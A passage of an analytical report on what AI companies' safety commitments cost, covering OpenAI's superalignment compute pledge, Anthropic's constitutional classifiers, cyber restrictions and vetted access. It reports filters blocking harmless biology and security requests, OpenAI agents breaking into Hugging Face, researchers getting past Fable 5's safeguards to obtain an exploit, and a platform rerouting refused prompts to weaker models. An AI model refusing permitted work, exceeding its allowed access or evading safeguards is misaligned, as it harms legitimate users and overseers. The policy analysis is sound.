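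The same two companies were also the only ones to show that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim that competition makes companies drop costly safety work, since few companies compete harder at the frontier. But they had the most capable models and therefore the most to test for, and both had much less revenue to protect in 2024 than two years later.

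### Weight security: secrecy or neglect

Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, whether the average is 17%, as in the study's abstract, or 23%, as in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the tables. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for this promise, which cover secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

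One explanation is neglect, since good security is expensive, slows researchers down, and is hard for outsiders to see. But neglect would be surprising, because companies have spent billions of dollars on their models and have their own financial reasons to prevent theft. The White House also asked them only to protect weights as they protect their most valuable trade secrets.

Secrecy fits that incentive better. A company has good reason to protect its weights but little reason to tell the public how, and too much detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators. A company can confirm that it has an insider-threat program without describing how it works. Secrecy may therefore explain the lack of detail, but not why most companies published nothing.

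Some of the zero scores have more mundane explanations. Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models, so it had less to keep secret. Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access because its policy described access controls in general without saying they applied to weights. Amazon did not get the point for insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship family of models.

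Public documents don't show whether a company that discloses little about its security is protecting its model weights. An outside assessor could find out by inspecting the defenses in confidence, without the company having to publish details that would help a thief.

Low scores on bug bounties are stronger evidence that companies neglected the commitment, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Anthropic announced its program even though it was invitation-only. Some of the low scores still result from vague wording. Salesforce said it had a bounty program but didn't specify that it covered AI systems, so it got no point.

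Vague promises can also produce scores that are too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, but a yes-or-no indicator can't show how much a company spends. The company had made a more measurable promise earlier in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said this was "not a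 small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. In May 2024 he and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

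Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike's public complaint supports their accounts. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

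Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled annually, it would use 1,500 units over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Four-year total | Share of all computing used |
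|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 units | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 units | 20 units | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 unit | 20 units | 1.3% |

Under the last two readings, OpenAI could have given the team far less than 20% in its first year without breaking its promise. Under the last one, it could leave nearly all of the computing until the final year, which ends in July 2027. The refused requests are better evidence than the missing 20%, because they suggest that OpenAI did not treat the work as the priority it had announced.

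Five US senators later asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to honor the pledge or, if it wasn't honoring it, what percentage of its computing it did devote to safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company also maintained that the computing had always been for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team.

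The original announcement partly supports that reply, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent systems, and described the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If it now counts product safety toward the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

The episode fits the claim that firms drop costly promises, because computing used for long-term research can't also be used to train or run products. OpenAI had also gained part of the benefit just by making the promise, as companies do when they announce climate targets, since the announcement advertised jobs for researchers.

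Office politics may explain as much as cost, though. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing got worse after the fight over Altman, and that the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. A company's promise may depend on whether one senior person is there to defend it, which the inequality leaves out because it treats the company as a single decision-maker.

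### Grades from 2026

No later study has repeated the White House scoring. The nearest equivalent is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had a panel of experts grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

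The top four companies had all signed the White House commitments, and none of the three that failed had. This doesn't show that signing made a difference, because the government had approached companies that were already prominent. Two of the three that failed, Mistral and xAI, had signed similar commitments in Seoul in 2024.

The index reduces the problem of secrecy by using information that companies supply as well as what they publish. But companies can decline to answer, and only five of eight responded to the survey for the previous edition (Fortune, 2025). The grades also cover governance and plans for controlling future systems, so a company that scored 80% in 2024 and received a C in 2026 did not necessarily get worse.

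The reviewers' comments on particular promises are more informative than the grades. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Keeping that kind of commitment would require a much bigger sacrifice than keeping any on the White House list.

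## Filters against chemical and biological misuse

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, but it still pays to run the classifiers it has used since May 2025 to stop its strongest models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The cost of most safety commitments is unknown, but Anthropic's researchers have published two sets of cost figures for these classifiers.

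### How the filters work

Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons, for example, allows high-school chemistry but rules out help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many harmless and harmful requests and answers for each item, and Anthropic trains smaller models to distinguish the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

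*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two such filters. The input filter checks the user's request. The output filter checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

A second model now has to process much of what the main model reads and writes, which takes computing power. Checking each answer once it is complete would be simpler, but users would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing the first word. A filter that checks each token as it is generated still has to keep up with the main model.

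If Anthropic sets the filter's threshold low, the filter catches more dangerous answers but also frustrates more customers by blocking harmless ones, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask about the same pathogen. A more accurate classifier would miss fewer dangerous answers and block fewer harmless ones. However, Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally did better at a fixed rate of false positives, so greater accuracy also requires more computing power.

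### The first cost figures

Anthropic's prototype filters were unusable as a product. The company had built them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the filters were meant to protect, and they refused about 44% of the traffic on its chat service, Claude.ai. But they protected the model well. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get past the filters, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

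Sharma and colleagues then built the filters from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted topics. In automated tests the new system blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points.

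That is only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. It is also lower than it would be for a broader filter, because this version covered only chemical weapons. A system using the same method, with rules that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### How Anthropic cut the cost

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a system that needed much less computing. They first replaced the earlier pair of classifiers, one reading the request and the other the answer, with a single classifier that reads both together. This made the filter harder to fool but increased the computing it needed by 50%.

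The saving came from running that classifier less often. A cheaper filter checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the classifier. The first filter can be overly sensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check, which the user never notices.

In the final version, the low-compute filter is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. Because the probe reuses the main model's processing of the text, it adds almost no computation. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

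Suppose that the expensive classifier costs three units per request and a cheap separate classifier costs one. Checking 100 requests with the expensive classifier alone costs 300 units. If the cheap classifier checks all 100 and passes 10 on to the expensive one, the total is 100 + 30, or 130 units. If a nearly free probe replaces the cheap classifier and passes on 5.5% of requests, as it did in Anthropic's test, the total is about 16.5 units. Switching from the cheap classifier to the probe therefore cuts the cost about eightfold, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. Newer models and better engineering saved more.

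| System | Computing, relative to the earlier pair of filters | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the final version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It withstood attacks better than the others, with one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

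Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. By their own measurements, the earlier pair of filters refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system cut refusals by about a third. It refused slightly more than the two versions before it, and its large improvement was in reducing the computing required.

The 3.5% is a share of what the earlier filters used, not of what the main model uses. If the earlier filters added 23.7%, the new ones add about 0.8%. This is approximate because the earlier filters in the 2026 comparison differed slightly from those in the 2025 paper. Amodei's figure of close to 5% is several times higher, but he was describing only some of Anthropic's models, which may have run heavier filters.

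### What the figures mean for a large service

Consider a service that handles 10 million requests a day and spends $1 million a day on computing before it adds any filters.

| Filters | Requests refused per day | Extra computing per day | Extra computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version (0.38% refused, 23.7% more computing) | 38,000 | $237,000 | $87 million |
| 2026 version (0.05% refused, about 0.8% more computing) | 5,000 | $8,300 | $3 million |

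With the wider rules that refused 1.74% of traffic, the 2025 version would turn away 174,000 requests a day.

Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes. When a filter looks for something very rare, most of what it blocks will be harmless unless it is almost perfect. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the service gets 100 dangerous requests a day. Even if the 2026 filters catch every one, the other 4,900 refusals are of harmless requests.

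The average also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the 2026 filters would refuse 5% of those requests and the 2025 filters 38%. Actual refusals are less concentrated, but they still fall more heavily on scientific requests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

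Running a classifier for a year would cost $1.8 billion at Amodei's 5%, the figure used in the earlier comparison with a six-week delay. At 0.8%, it would cost about $300 million, much less than even the direct cost of the delay.

### The work across the company

These figures leave out most of the staff time. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out its safety framework and later led its rewrite, describes a project that involved many departments. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers who complained about false positives and decided who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to work with the cloud companies that sell access to Claude on their own platforms to make sure they ran the same filters.

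Much of this depended on people who had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the framework, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and the protection would have been weak. The framework gave everyone the same goal, and the executive responsible for it met regularly with the departments involved.

Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters justified the effort. He doesn't regard novices making weapons with AI as the most serious danger, although he expects some of the skills Anthropic developed to be useful against other kinds of misuse. He also wants companies to reduce as much risk as they can per unit of "business pain", and fears that burdensome measures with modest benefits will turn people against safety work in general. Because he was arguing for replacing the old framework, he had reason to find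 fault with it. His praise for its effect on the filters is therefore more credible, while his doubts about their value call for more caution.

### The promise after the framework changed

In the version of its framework that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The filters are in the first group. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones, with exemptions for trusted users. If a model could help a well-funded team design new weapons, the company promises to apply protection at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

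This is a fairly low bar, because Anthropic's newer filters are already more robust than its first ones. But the company also says it will maintain or strengthen its protections over time, and unlike some of its more demanding commitments, this one has no condition about competitors.

Even firms that keep only the promises that are easy to keep would have kept this one. Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026, a month before Anthropic replaced the framework, and by then the filters needed very little computing and refused few customers. A better test would be whether Anthropic kept the filters when they became burdensome again in June.

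### Broader filters for a stronger model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for the general public. Anthropic's earlier filters had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry because it was worried about well-funded groups as well as novices, and because the new model was much better at real scientific work. It also screened for hacking and for attempts to copy the model's abilities.

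Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which disrupts customers less than a refusal because they still get an answer. Anthropic reported that all the filters together were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the average session contains ten requests and the filters block one request in each affected session, they would block up to 0.5% of all requests, ten times the rate in the December test. This comparison is rough because the new figure also covers filters against hacking and copying.

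In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed it by "weeks or months". In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic accepted a higher direct cost D, in frustrated customers, to avoid raising q, the risk of losing its competitive position. Competition made the filters cruder, but Anthropic did not release the model without them.

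Customers complained at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that the filters also caught questions about mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, posted that the filters had blocked a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and that he was giving up on the model. Other users threatened to cancel subscriptions. Complaints on social media don't measure how many people left.

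In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change helped students, patients and doctors most. The filters still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic advises customers not to use Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development.

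### Blocked scientists and trusted users

Scientists ran into the filters both before and after Fable 5. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes how he and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several models to review the research on a laboratory method that removes human cells from patient samples so that any microbes are easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The earlier Claude Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight models they tried.

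Quick graded the answers, giving 85% to the best ones from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75% to the one from Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost 5 cents and took three and a half minutes, while Opus 5's cost $2.15. With only one question and one grader, this is weak evidence of which model is better at biology, but it shows how easily a scientist whom Claude turns away can find a replacement. The researcher also found the filters inconsistent. Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in genetics but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week.

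False positives can also hinder public health work. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents.

Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to win these customers back. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, calls the field by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The company has built its own laboratory and bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock.

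Exemptions let Anthropic serve such customers without weakening the filters for everyone else. In 2025, Anthropic already gave some users access to models without the filters after its staff checked that their organization was legitimate, that they followed its policies and that their systems were secure. When it launched Fable 5, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a similar program within weeks. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, still described such a program as a priority. The company has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive filters. Researchers can now apply through it to use the company's newest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

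Vetting is slow and does not remove the underlying problem, because a legitimate institution can do dangerous research. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, and the company later linked it to a military research institute. The application described the researchers as civilians, so a reviewer who saw nothing else might have approved it.

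### OpenAI and the open-weight developers

OpenAI also screens for biological misuse, with a system that resembles Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a more expensive one looks for danger. The companies differ more in how much they are willing to block. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

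That reason may be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants those customers. Nobody outside the two companies has the data to judge which has chosen the better balance, which requires knowing both how many dangerous requests each one misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Despite the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei feared, neither has dropped its classifiers so far, though Anthropic has lost customers' goodwill over its broader filters and OpenAI has an incentive to keep its own narrow.

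Developers of open-weight models can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without a separate classifier. These developers avoid most of the costs described in this section, and scientists whose requests Claude refuses turn to their models.

They also limit what Anthropic's filters can achieve. In the chikungunya case, the request came through an outside platform that, when Claude rejected a prompt, sent it to other models with weaker safeguards. The filter still helps if those models are much less capable. Anthropic justifies the broad filters on Fable 5 by arguing that the model could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere. If an open-weight model catches up, Anthropic will still lose the same customers by blocking their requests, but it will prevent much less harm.

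## Limits on cyber capabilities in products sold to the public

Filters against hacking inconvenience programmers, who are a much larger group of customers than the scientists mostly affected by filters against biological weapons. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. A bank's security team and a criminal gang may therefore ask a model the same question about the same code, and a filter that refuses one will also refuse the other.

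Cyber defenders also often need output that could be used in an attack. A vaccine researcher can usually work without instructions for making a weapon, but a penetration tester, whom a company pays to try to break into its systems, needs exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). An AI developer that prevents its models from writing exploits therefore withholds something that honest customers want to buy.

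Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". With this margin, a user who tricks the classifier slightly will usually get only a harmless answer. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

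### How much the models refuse

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives refusal figures for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model at the time, with versions for customers the company has vetted through its Daybreak program. The program has two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for those who need to write exploits.

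| Model | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol made almost no difference, so nearly all of these refusals come from the model's own training. OpenAI can switch off a filter for a trusted customer, but it had to build a separate model to undo the training. The test covers only the riskiest work, and the filters probably matter more for the code reviews and malware analysis that OpenAI recommends Blue for.

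Refusals may also fall more heavily on honest customers than on attackers, because a security professional, unlike an attacker, has no reason to disguise a question. In a different test, which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), Sol refused only 59% of requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model OpenAI released in September, refused 91.5% in the jailbreak test.

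OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted. They can interrupt long tasks, as well as work that has no obvious connection to security. If a monitor flags the model for possibly exceeding its instructions, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running inside another company's software stops.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. The developers have not said how many sales this costs them. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks, and Quartz (2026) reports that this overrides agreements in which it had promised some business customers to keep none of their traffic.

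### Why Fable 5 went offline

Researchers at Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5's cyber safeguards that let them make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. This led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its launch, and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, meant for vetted partners. The controls barred foreigners from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

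Anthropic maintains that the Amazon researchers got only as far as its safety margin. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, the government shut down a product over a capability that anyone could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

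To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by taking staff from other teams. McCann (2026) told business customers not to expect a simple return to normal in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

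In this case, Anthropic lost all sales of its best public model for 19 days, which is the penalty P in the earlier inequality. A developer that fears the same treatment has a commercial reason to block more requests, even if the extra blocking prevents little harm.

### Releases to vetted customers

Anthropic had not released the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside companies and organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others. According to the model-comparison site LLM Stats, the company's safety framework did not require this restriction, so Anthropic voluntarily gave up public sales of its best model for about two months.

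Fortune (2026) points out that the wait ended just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its public offering. Commercial pressure may have shortened the wait, but Anthropic had also built stronger safeguards in the meantime.

| Model | First users of its full cyber abilities | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organizations | Nothing until Fable 5 in June |
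| GPT-6 Astra, September | A small group of testers | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Vetted defenders | A version with safeguards, about two weeks later |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Some Daybreak Red customers | Nothing |

OpenAI restricted Astra because it was the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The testers with full access include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026).

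Google's restriction was the shortest. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Google offered Argon first to members of its Fairwind Program, who could use it without the usual guardrails. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards.

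By 28 October, Argon had been widely available for two weeks and Google was already announcing its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which again went to defenders first (Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*). Two weeks may be long enough to correct a filter that blocks too much, but it gives defenders little time to find flaws in their software, write fixes and get everyone to install them. Google lost very little by waiting, so the delay is weak evidence that it would accept a long one.

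OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a specialized product with no public version. OpenAI reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

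### How vetting turns a refusal into a sale

Vetting works like Anthropic's exemptions for biologists. It lets a developer sell to a bank while refusing a criminal gang. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak members, makes them sign legal statements about how they will use the models, and monitors what they do. Since September, members with individual accounts have also needed a physical security key to log in.

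Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks, limits access to a member's own security teams and forbids resale. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco put its cyber models into products they sell. This brings in customers whom OpenAI could not easily vet one by one, but OpenAI then relies on the resellers to notice misuse.

Vetted customers may even pay more than the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price of $75 per million tokens of output. That is 2.5 times the $30 for Daybreak Blue, according to Park, a writer at the news site Forkast. Suppose the customers whom a safeguard turns away would have spent S at the lower price. If the developer approves a share a of them and charges m times as much, it recovers

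a × m × S

With m at 2.5, approving 40% of these customers recovers all the lost revenue, and approving 20% recovers half. The calculation assumes that approved customers use as much as they would have at the lower price. It also leaves out the cost of vetting them and training the special model.

So far, the developers have given much of this access away. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The higher prices for restricted models may not last. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, but Mythos 5 cost $10, the same as the public Fable 5, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*. At that price, selling to vetted customers recovers sales that the restrictions would otherwise lose, but it earns no premium over the public model.

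Still, Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales to cyber defenders a critical source of revenue. The public restriction helps those sales, because few customers would apply for vetted access if the ordinary product could do the same work. The restriction therefore raises the reward R as well as the direct cost D. Firms will probably find this kind of limit easier to keep than a pause, which leaves them with nothing to sell.

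Vetting also creates an incentive to approve more customers. Fairwind already has 650 partners, compared with the roughly 50 that first received Mythos Preview. Staff at each new partner could misuse the model or lose control of an account. A developer could keep its public model heavily restricted but steadily weaken the protection by admitting more people to the private one.

### How soon open models catch up

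A restriction prevents misuse only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published an estimate of how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from earlier months.

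On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

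Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

At the same lag, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured. The next open model to appear was still well behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, worked with AISI to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July:

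- In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.
- It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.
- In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never got as far as running commands of its choice. The best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular also found that the best closed models remain clearly more reliable in long attacks. But Kimi K3 had begun to solve tasks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

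### Time for repairs, or customers for someone else

Supporters of restricted releases want defenders to fix as many flaws as they can before open models catch up. Google DeepMind (2026) gave this reason for limiting an earlier cyber model to governments and trusted partners. Google has since fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for the Firefox flaws.

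The number of flaws found overstates the benefit, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux flaws to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed patches. The maintainers still have to check each patch, and thousands of organizations then have to update their systems. If that takes longer than four to seven months, attackers with open models will find many of the same flaws still unpatched.

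Critics can reply that restrictions mostly send customers elsewhere. A programmer whom Fable 5 refuses can try Astra, Argon or an open model, just as the biologists in the previous section did. Price is no obstacle, since Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* puts Argon's introductory price at $10 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Astra in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 supports the critics, because if eight other models could write the exploit that caused the suspension, blocking it on Fable 5 protects almost nobody.

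The critics' argument is stronger for routine work, such as finding common flaws or debugging code, which open models already do well. For the hardest attacks, the restrictions seem to delay attackers, since the best closed models took control of the browser's code in about half of the tests and Kimi K3 never did. Developers who blocked only those attacks would lose few customers and still slow down attackers. They block much more, partly because their classifiers can't separate those attacks from other requests that precisely and partly because a mistake could lead to another suspension.

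Even a well-chosen limit would have to loosen as open models improve. Outsiders could not tell whether a developer relaxed a filter because it no longer prevented much harm or because the developer was giving in to competition, unless the developer had said in advance how capable open models would have to become before it relaxed the filter.

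## Testing before release and access for outside evaluators

Developers test their models to decide which ones need filters, vetted access or a longer wait before release. For this testing, a developer has to pay staff and outside experts, may have to hold a model back until testing is finished, and may have to show outsiders information it would rather keep secret.

### Money, time and secrets

Money is the easiest of these costs to measure. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier models. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is less than the lower estimate for running its classifiers, about $300 million.

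Some outside evaluators cost a developer even less. The nonprofit research lab Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, which has to supply only computing power, equipment and desks.

Skilled evaluators' time may be scarcer than money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they got six days on site, at most 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

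Delaying a release costs a developer far more than paying evaluators. In the earlier example, a six-week delay to a new model directly cost $1.6 billion, or nearly $40 million a day. A year of the Accenture program therefore costs Anthropic about as much as a five-day delay, not counting the risk that the company loses its position by waiting.

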